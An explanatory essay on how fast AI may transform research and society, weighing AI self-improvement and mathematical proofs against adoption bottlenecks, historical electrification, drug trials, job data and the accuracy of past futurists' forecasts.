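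The evidence on how much computing power matters is contradictory. When *AI 2027* asked AI researchers how they would manage with a tenth of their computing power, they expected to make progress 40% more slowly. If computing power had a weight of two-thirds, they would be 78% slower. The researchers may have misjudged their own work, and a tenfold cut may be a poor guide to what would happen if labour grew a thousandfold. The forum post proposes measuring the effect of computing power by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets. Until someone does this, the evidence doesn't justify a confident forecast in either direction.

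### AI proofs of famous problems

All of these models begin with AI that can do research as well as people can. In mathematics, AI now does better than people in at least one respect. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient method can give even a slightly better approximation than the standard ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper horribly written and full of "alien craziness", built around a completely new kind of code. In November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.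 djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, writes that AI, or people with heavy help from it, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and that this has no precedent in the history of science.

These results are strong evidence that AI can do more than rearrange what people already know. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer found in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching. Most of the rest were general proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer described the solutions to two completely different problems as "deeply creative". Both used a favourite technique of his.

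Mathematics is also about the most favourable field for AI. Its problems are already stated precisely, and a program such as Lean can check a proof line by line, as it did in full for 42% of OpenAI's results. No experiments are needed, so the shortage of computing power that might hold back AI research hardly matters. Leech and colleagues report that each result took about three hours of the computing that OpenAI sells to ordinary subscribers. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and released results on roughly one in eleven, a very high success rate for major open problems. In a field where each attempt needed weeks of experiments and good answers were hard to tell from bad ones, ten failures for every success would take up a great deal of time and effort.

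The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) has pointed out that solving problems quickly creates a shortage of good ones. Anyone can invent endless open problems, such as calculating a very distant digit of pi, but very few teach us anything. He compares this to running out of drinking water beside an ocean. AI that solves good problems faster than people can pose them will have to become good at posing them too. Aaronson adds that hardly anyone yet understands the new proofs. He knows of no direct practical use for them, but he has no doubt that some of the ideas would be useful once people understood them.

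### AI papers that failed

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at work that nobody can check automatically. The study is part of CRUX, a project that tests AI on long, messy tasks. In CRUX's first experiment, described in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent got an iPhone app through Apple's review and into the App Store.

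For the new study, the researchers found two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data. The researchers gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, more credit for renting processors, and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

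They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Twelve collaborators had forecast a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept".

The agents failed mostly through poor judgement. The one studying personas had planned to spend 42 hours exploring approaches but settled on one after five. The other dropped each of its early ideas after a weak test, then concluded that no approach of that kind could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent. They also asked AI reviewers for comments. Their own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again.

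The agents did much better at engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The only obstacle the agents failed to overcome was a bug in the software that ran them.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The group also includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who are well-known sceptics of rapid change, though it published the reviews and many of the agents' records so that others could judge them. When the researchers repeated one test with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that model failed in nearly all the same ways. Both models are now out of date, and the group plans to repeat the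 tests with newer ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

The chasm would matter less if AI companies could make most of their progress through work whose results can be checked. Making a model train faster or score higher on a test is a well-defined goal, but Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is like this. The AI reviewers might also help close the chasm, since developers could train agents to satisfy them. That would work only if the reviewers can recognise good research, and we can't tell from two bad papers whether they do.

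### How much of the research do AI companies hand over?

The companies' own figures show a similar unevenness. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, up from a few per cent in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's engineers were delivering about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Research has plainly not sped up by the same factor.

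Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 its model made the program three times as fast on average, and by April 2026 a newer one made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The models' judgement improved much more slowly. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* describes a test in which models saw the record of a research session up to the point where a human made a mistake. The newer model chose a better next step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for a model from November 2025. The test somewhat overstates the models' judgement, because it includes only moments when the human was about to err.

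*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes OpenAI's November 2026 report that its agents could complete, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. These results complicate the idea that AI has mastered engineering and lacks only judgement. OpenAI said that humans were still central to AI development.

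Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). This is the figure closest to a share of all research. Suppose, generously, that Claude did that 26% instantly and for free, and that people moved to the remaining 74%. If every part of the work were needed in fixed proportions, so that the slowest part limited the whole, the company's research could go at most 35% faster. If Claude did 90% of the work, the research could go at most ten times as fast. The figure's growth over the next few years will therefore be much better evidence about self-improvement than its present level.

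## Why might capable AI still take decades to change society?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that society would still take decades to change even if AI companies automated most of their research and built systems far more capable than today's. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies and expect AI to spread as those did, through people and organisations that take time to change.

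In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommend policies for keeping people in control of it. They present their forecast as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

### Four stages, each with a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and then organisations, laws and habits adapt. The examples and measures below come from Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* for a World Bank conference.

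| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | AI can do a task without doing it reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
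| Adaptation | Products personalised to an extreme degree | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

Products lag behind methods mainly because of the gap between capability and reliability. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) gave the example of an AI agent with 70% accuracy. If the agent always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a company can give it those tasks and keep the rest. If it fails at random 30% of the time on any task, someone has to check everything. None of the agent benchmarks that his team examined distinguished between these two cases. The team then tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability, which includes consistency and the ability to recognise one's own mistakes, rose by only five or ten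 percentage points.

Users also have good reason to be slow to adopt AI when mistakes are dangerous. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' close reading of the essay, quotes its example of a tool the company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

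Slow adoption then holds back invention, because developers learn from use. The chess program AlphaZero surpassed every human after a few hours of playing against itself, which was possible because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to show that each version worked on real roads before they could safely try the next one more widely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the most consequential work to resemble driving more than chess.

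No single user can complete the last stage, adaptation. A hospital, for example, might need to reorganise its staff, renegotiate its insurance and wait for a change in the law. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the problems this causes have become obvious.

### Limits outside the AI system

Faster progress in the laboratory would help with invention and, to some extent, with products, but Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is that it would do little to speed up the later stages. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they restated their thesis as one about cause and effect. They argued that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, and that many of the limits on its power are external to the system. If a model became ten times more capable, a law against using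 it would still apply, a law firm's unwritten knowledge would still be unwritten, and doctors would still have to wait just as long to learn whether a patient's cancer had come back.

For the same reason, they wrote that disappointment with GPT-5, which OpenAI had just released, shouldn't be taken as support for their thesis, and that a breakthrough the next day wouldn't count against it. They expected the world of 2027 to look "pretty much like" that of 2025. But in a footnote to the guide, on their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they acknowledged that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

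Narayanan made this exception more prominent in his July 2026 keynote. He said the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. He was not very worried about that, because he regards recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate achievements, none of which implies another. He thinks existing AI could transform the economy even if models stopped improving, as people dealt with the obstacles over a couple of decades. On this view, a country that reached AGI first would not automatically gain the economic rewards.

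Reliability, one of the obstacles on Narayanan's list, fits this account badly because it is a property of the AI system that companies can improve in the laboratory. He also reports that it is the concern people cite most often. If unreliability is the main thing stopping firms from handing work to AI, a more reliable model could speed up adoption quite suddenly.

By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were paying more attention to how people could shorten the delay. When they and Rishi Bommasani announced STABL, a new research organisation, Kapoor and colleagues explained their position with a chart. Its vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and its horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks. People who think superintelligence will remove every bottleneck are at the top left. They include many heads of AI companies and, surprisingly,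 some of the industry's strongest critics. People who treat existing institutions as fixed and insist that technology adapt to them are at the bottom right. STABL is at the top right because it takes both AI's power and the bottlenecks seriously.

Kapoor and his colleagues criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also ask whether computer simulations could speed up drug testing. If reforms like these succeeded, AI would change society sooner, so their forecast of "decades" depends partly on whether people take their advice.

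### How long factories took to go electric

Much of the evidence for this timescale is historical, and the best-known case is the electrification of American factories. The economist Robert Solow had joked that the computer age was visible everywhere but in the productivity statistics, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* In 1990 the economic historian Paul David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about electricity. The dates before 1919 below come from *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online guide to David's paper. The two later figures come from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

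| Date | Electricity in American factories |
|---|---|
| 1881 | The first central power stations open |
| 1899 | Electric motors provide less than 5% of the power that drives machinery |
| 1900s and 1910s | Many owners add motors to their existing shafts and belts |
| After 1914–17 | Electricity from the utilities becomes much cheaper |
| 1919 | Electricity provides just over 50% of factory power |
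| 1929 | Electricity provides nearly 80% |

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The building needed strong walls to hold the shafts up and several floors to keep them short. Owners at first used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting, which changed little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. The factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work, and a repair in one department no longer stopped all the others. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the transition to 1880–1930.

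Engineers had understood the potential of electric factories by 1900. But the best design required a new building, and it didn't pay to scrap an old one that still worked. The first fully electric plants therefore appeared in fast-growing industries such as tobacco and transport equipment. Architects and electrical engineers also had to learn the new designs one site at a time.

For about three decades, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. In David's statistics, the spread of electric motors accounts for about half of this acceleration. David and Wright add that mass immigration from Europe had ended, which made labour much more expensive and gave employers another reason to use it efficiently.

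Electricity took about 40 years to produce its main gains in factories, mostly because buildings and habits were slow to change rather than because the motors were faulty. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work the IMF (2025) summarises, found that steam's gains came only after 1830, some 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Computers seem to have been quicker, since the microprocessor dates from about 1970 and American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. If the delay has shrunk from about 60 years to 40 and then to 25, AI's might be about 15, which would put the gains in the late 2030s. Three cases with debatable starting dates can't support a firm forecast, but they suggest that the historical argument is compatible with a wait of less than two decades.

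AI adoption could also be faster or slower than the comparison with factories suggests. Most office workers can use AI on the computers they already have, so their employers don't need to wait for a building to wear out. But David pointed out that a firm's data and procedures never physically wear out, so age alone will not force the firm to replace them.

### Twelve years to make a drug

Medicine is the clearest example of an external limit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that discovering a drug takes four years and testing it in patients takes another eight. If AI made discovery instant, the drug would arrive after eight years instead of twelve, only a third sooner. To make the whole process ten times as fast, the trials would also have to shrink from eight years to about 14 months. Narayanan says real clinical trials take 10 to 15 years and often involve thousands of participants.

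Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was much more optimistic in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He accepted that slow experiments, missing data and human institutions limit what intelligence can do, but he thought that much of the progress in biology comes from a few powerful discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. Scientists could have made many of these discoveries years earlier, so he expected millions of very capable AI systems to make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

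Amodei also argued that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. That number falls roughly with the square of the benefit, so a trial of a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients. The first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked very well, and regulators authorised them in under a year.

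This is a good argument for only some treatments. The vaccine trials finished quickly partly because so many people were catching the disease. If researchers gave healthy 50-year-olds a drug that prevents dementia, they could wait decades to see the benefit, however well it worked. They could finish sooner only if regulators accepted an earlier sign, such as a change in the blood, as good enough evidence.

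In Amodei's favor, the eight-year delay in the illustration does not by itself rule out a century of progress in a decade. The illustration measures the wait for one drug, but many drugs can go through trials at the same time. If AI discovered a century's worth of drugs in a year and they all entered trials together, they could all be ready eight years later, though patients would notice almost nothing before then. This would require enough hospitals and volunteers for all the trials, and it would fail wherever designing one drug depended on the results for another.

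### Can AI work on its own obstacles?

AI Futures, which published *AI 2027*, argues in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that they have looked at the wrong adopters, because the most aggressive users will set the pace, not the most conservative. A hospital that bought a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the software to its records and train its staff. But a doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan can type it into a chatbot, and many did so before their hospitals had a policy on it. AI Futures thinks AI can fit into existing work much as a new assistant would, because it is so general and in some ways so similar to a person.

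*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a stronger version of the argument, from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Highly capable AI could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems of its own deployment. Adopting it would then be more like hiring someone than rebuilding a factory, since companies routinely take on employees without redesigning their buildings or waiting for the law to change.

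*AI 2027* also focuses less on the whole economy than on three groups of users: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so they could automate their own research while hospitals were still deciding whether to adopt it. Once they had superintelligence, it could help overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

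On self-driving cars, the team answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so AI needs decades only because it learns so inefficiently from experience. If it learned as well as a person does, this limit would mostly disappear. But a company would still have to prove that its car was safe. Drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car is no more dangerous than that, the company would need about 300 million miles without a death, however quickly the car had learned. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, could drive that far in just over seven months. The main obstacle would then be getting permission to put so many unproven cars on the road, which is a political decision.

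"External" limits therefore vary widely in how much capable AI could weaken them. AI could plausibly learn an office's unwritten habits, redesign its procedures or write a better application to a regulator. It can't make a slow disease progress faster, and it can persuade voters or officials to relax a rule only if they are willing to be persuaded. Narayanan and Kapoor give little reason to think that office habits, procedures and paperwork would hold AI back for decades if it could do most of what a skilled employee does. Their argument is much stronger for limits set by the pace of a disease or the consent of voters and officials.

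Factory electrification also suggests that aggressive adopters don't set the pace for everyone. Fast-growing industries built modern plants early, but manufacturing as a whole took until the 1920s to electrify. This lag is less reassuring if the early adopters are AI companies or armies, since either could change the world a good deal before most businesses caught up.

### Many users, but how much use?

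More than a billion people now use AI. According to Anthropic (2025), 40% of American employees said they used it at work, twice the share in 2023. The internet took about five years to reach the adoption that AI reached in two.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures count people who have tried AI, not how much they do with it. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The study behind these figures estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that it saved about a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it. Narayanan and Kapoor also reported in the 2025 guide that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. That share rose sharply once GPT-5 began to select such models automatically.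 A change to the product quickly removed this barrier, which suggests that low use of a feature isn't always a sign that people are slow to change their habits.

Survey results also depend heavily on the question. The *AI 2027* team cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Surveys of companies give lower figures than surveys of workers. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) found that only a small minority of American firms had adopted AI, mostly large ones and those in fields such as information technology. Many employees were probably using it even though their employer hadn't decided to adopt it.

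We can infer little about the eventual pace of change from shallow use in the first few years. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology often become less productive at first, because they are spending time and money on reorganisation, and gain only later. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Under this pattern, early productivity statistics are disappointing whether the technology will transform the economy in five years or thirty.

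### Paid projects and rewritten programs

The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI can complete entire paid projects. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and count it as a success only if it is at least as good.

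| Date | Best AI agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% |

The mid-2026 figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the latest comes from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2. A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI improves quickly only on exam-like tests, because these are real projects and the work has to satisfy someone who has seen what a professional would deliver. But the index measures capability rather than adoption. A client whose agent succeeds four times in ten doesn't know which four, so they still have to check every result and pay someone to redo the failures.

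Programmers have gone furthest in handing real work to AI. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code. Engineer's Codex reported in November that the engineer who did most of the work said the AI cost about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

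Rewriting software is unusually easy to hand over to AI because the old program already shows what the new one must do. Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone is accountable for. He estimates that writing code was only about a third of the work even before AI. In a rewrite, most of the deciding is already done. Yet the rewrites weaken David's argument about firms' old procedures. If information systems never wear out, firms keep them because replacing them is expensive, and AI has now made one kind of replacement much cheaper.

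For ordinary software, the evidence fits Narayanan's account well. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap* reports a 2026 study of 100,000 developers by Demirer, Yang and Musolff. AI agents increased coding activity by 180%, but releases of new software rose by only 30%, and people's use of apps hardly changed. If coding is a third of the time spent producing software and becomes 2.8 times as fast, with everything else unchanged, total output should rise by about 27%. This is close to the measured 30%, though the match may be partly luck, since more coding activity is not the same as faster coding. The result is also another example of a weak link limiting the whole process, because even instant coding would raise output by only 50% until AI took over some of the deciding and delivering too.

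### Jobs

American employment shows no sign of transformation yet. HRD America reported that unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 and that employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month, a tiny number in a workforce of more than 150 million. Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers ordinarily lay off more than a million people a month. Goldman also estimated that construction linked to data centres employed 319,000 more people than the earlier trend implied.

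The layoff count could be too high or too low. Narayanan says that in every case his team examined, the company was under financial pressure and found it convenient to blame AI. But the count leaves out companies that quietly stop hiring junior staff, and the jobs report did show that hiring had stalled.

Radiology is Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite example of a job that survived AI. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but the magazine Prospect reported in 2025 that the clinic employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Employment of translators has stayed roughly stable, although AI translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago. Narayanan thinks that people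 wanted more of both kinds of work because AI made them cheaper.

Cheaper work protects jobs only while people still do an essential part of it. If AI could do everything a radiologist does, and the law allowed it, greater demand for scans would lead to more use of AI rather than more work for radiologists. The survival of these jobs is therefore good evidence about how AI that does some of the tasks affects employment, but much weaker evidence about AI that could do them all.

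### Observations that would separate the two views

Most of what has happened since 2025 fits both views. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to improve quickly while jobs changed slowly. *AI 2027* forecasts the largest effects only after AI companies have automated their own research, so stable employment in 2026 does not contradict it either. Huge user numbers, a famous proof, or a month of little change in productivity statistics are therefore weak evidence for choosing between the two views.

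The predictions diverge once AI can reliably do most of the work that people do on computers:

| What to watch | If external limits set the pace | If capable AI can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trials and approvals | They get faster only after governments reform the rules | They get much faster within a few years, with AI designing trials and handling applications |
| Hospitals, courts and banks | People keep control of important decisions for decades | Institutions soon hand over decisions to keep up with rivals |
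| Output per worker | Growth picks up over a decade or two | Growth jumps within a few years |
| Paid work | People move into specifying and supervising what AI does | Many whole jobs disappear, including the supervising |

Freelance work should provide an early test, because clients can switch from a person to an AI agent without a new building, a new law or a long contract. If AI could do nine in ten of the projects in the Remote Labor Index and clients still hired almost as many freelancers two years later, Narayanan and Kapoor would have strong evidence that habits and the need for supervision slow adoption even where there are few other barriers. A rapid collapse in freelance hiring would be a serious problem for their account of early adoption, but much weaker evidence about hospitals, where a doctor who relies on AI can still be sued and a new drug still needs trials.

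## How have past forecasts of fast and slow change turned out?

It will take a few years to tell from the market for freelance work who is right. In the meantime, we can check the many older forecasts from both sides whose dates have passed.

A fair test of past forecasts requires predictions specific enough to be wrong, which rules out claims that something "may" happen. It must also sample predictions without regard to whether they came true, because a futurist who gets 20 of 500 right can still advertise the 20 hits. Finally, it must compare the results with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing will change or that present trends will continue, because forecasters can earn a respectable score by predicting the obvious.

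However, simple rules can miss rare, important changes. Collier (2026) points out in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* that at almost any moment in history, it would have been correct to predict that you would not live through the Industrial Revolution. Someone who repeated that prediction every decade from the Middle Ages onwards would have been right nearly every time, but would have missed the most important event of the period. A forecaster's accuracy during periods of slow change is therefore little evidence of whether they would notice such a period ending.

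### Futurists and science-fiction writers

Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger, graded well-known futurists on their predictions that had come due. He used Wikipedia's list of futurists to avoid choosing them himself, and counted a prediction as right only if it was right as written. Four of Kurzweil's 59 predictions (7%) were right. The physicist Michio Kaku, who had called Kurzweil's predictions "preposterous", scored 3%, and the business writer Patrick Dixon did best with 10%. Most of the others had made predictions that were too vague to grade or had not yet come due.

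Luu found that these futurists tended to apply one big idea to everything and to know little about the subjects they applied it to. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within ten years. The actual increase was about 0.3 years annually worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Dixon concluded from the falling price of phone lines that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. In *Future Shock*, Toffler listed the speed of travel among his accelerating trends shortly before it stopped rising.

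Pessimists' forecasts were no more accurate. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When that didn't happen, he changed the date in the text to "1970s and 1980s".

For contrast, Luu looked at people whose predictions he remembered as good. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right as written, and Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives described the coming internet with what Luu calls "uncanny accuracy". All of them knew their subject in great detail. Luu admits that choosing them from memory may have biased the comparison. The economist Bryan Caplan, also in this group, reported winning all 23 of his public bets, mostly by betting against people with extreme expectations. His excellent record is the closest in Luu's study to that of a slow-paced forecaster, but a person who bets this way will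 never predict a big change until it is almost certain.

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky judged futurists much more favorably. He asked a small research firm, Arb Research, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction and became famous for their stories rather than their foresight. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and none of their fiction, and Karnofsky counted the predictions made at least 30 years ahead.

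| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ignoring the ambiguous ones | Share right, counting those as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction by how far it departed from what people already expected. Leaving out ambiguous cases, Asimov was right on 10 of 21 difficult predictions, Clarke on 14 of 24 and Heinlein on 1 of 17. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two off the ground.

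Karnofsky concludes that the three were collectively "mediocre" but far from clueless. The weakness in the data is that most of the predictions had no dates, so Arb assigned each undated prediction the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones. Only 25 predictions were difficult, purely about technology and clearly dated. Of these, 11 were right, 7 wrong and 7 ambiguous.

### Why the reviewers disagree

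Part of the gap between 7% and nearly half comes from the grading rules. Arb gave credit for a statement that people "may well" use computers to the full to foster creativity. Luu would not have graded it, because it could not have turned out false. He also objects to setting near misses aside, but counting every doubtful case as a failure would still leave Asimov and Clarke far ahead of Kurzweil, as the last column of the table shows. The rest of the gap must come from the forecasters themselves, what they predicted, or how generously Arb interpreted their predictions.

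Kurzweil's measured accuracy depends heavily on how his predictions are graded. One of his business partners credits him with 86% accuracy. Volunteers on LessWrong graded two sets of predictions he made in 1999, one for 2009 and one for 2019. Karnofsky reports that they rated about as many of the 2009 predictions true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, false or weakly false predictions outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one, and 52% were rated simply "false".

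Luu went back to the data for 2019 and found that those percentages came from adding up all the volunteers' grades. Since volunteers had skipped whichever predictions they liked, some predictions counted far more than others. He averaged the grades for each prediction instead, and only 3 of the 105 came out as true, against 32 as false. Averaging is biased too, because a single dissenting grade pulls a prediction away from either end of the scale. But that affects both ends, so it can't explain why about ten times as many predictions came out as false as came out as true.

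The two reviewers also use the record to answer different questions. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can ever foresee something non-obvious decades ahead, and Asimov's record is decent evidence that they can. He argues that even Asimov's hit rate of about 50% would be reason enough to take forecasts of transformative AI seriously. Luu asks whether a futurist's picture of the world would have misled people who relied on it. Kurzweil's would have, because they would have expected nanotube computers and realistic full-body virtual reality by 2019.

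Karnofsky moves too quickly from Asimov's predictions to forecasts about AI. Predicting a phone with a screen was clever, but it was a much smaller claim than predicting a new Industrial Revolution, and a hit rate on smaller claims does not carry over to larger ones. Luu noticed that Kurzweil's few successful predictions tended to be dull, such as the continued spread of cochlear implants. Luu also doubts that today's more careful methods help as much as Karnofsky thinks. The main model behind Karnofsky's AI forecasts put the chance of transformative AI anywhere from 34% to 88%, depending on the future price of computing power, which Luu thinks the model's makers had guessed.

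They come closest to agreeing about overconfidence. In a 2002 assessment of Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*, about 45% of the forecasts proved accurate. Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser thought Kahn and Wiener had written as if they were 90% to 95% sure. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but he thinks an overconfident forecast can still be worth having.

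### The deadlines of Vinge and Kurzweil

In 1993, Vinge forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. By the end of that period, in 2023, nobody had created it. It is fair to count the forecast as a miss, because no one could have checked a claim that the means existed but had not yet been used.

Vinge's outer dates, 2005 and 2030, have done better. Superhuman intelligence did not arrive before 2005, and four years remain until the end of 2030. AI can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but the best agent still fails to match a professional on more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. If superhuman intelligence arrives by the end of 2030, Vinge's central forecast will have been at most seven years too early, which would be remarkable for a claim made so far ahead. If it takes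 until 2100, his forecast will have been wrong in much the same way as Good's, which predicted it for the twentieth century.

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI in 2029 also can't be checked yet, but many of his shorter-term AI forecasts can. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the world's best chess player by 2000, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. He was much too early about language, expecting a voice-activated typewriter by 1985 and telephones that translated between speakers in the early 2000s. Luu judged that such translation was still "basically hopeless" in 2010.

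### What the superforecasters missed

Slow-paced futurists are harder to grade, because someone who says only that AGI is far away makes no claim we can check for decades. The best evidence comes from a tournament of 169 people held between June and October 2022. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", who had done exceptionally well at forecasting before. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

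Not all the participants were slow-paced futurists, and the superforecasters had earned their reputation on a wide range of questions. But the superforecasters expected less change in AI than the experts did, and both groups expected much less than happened. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the result AI achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
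| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. A single event forecast at 2.3% proves little by happening, since about one in 43 such events should happen. Four such surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, and a person who had given each result a 50% chance would have scored better than either group. However, the four misses are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, because a general improvement in language models would raise all of these scores together.

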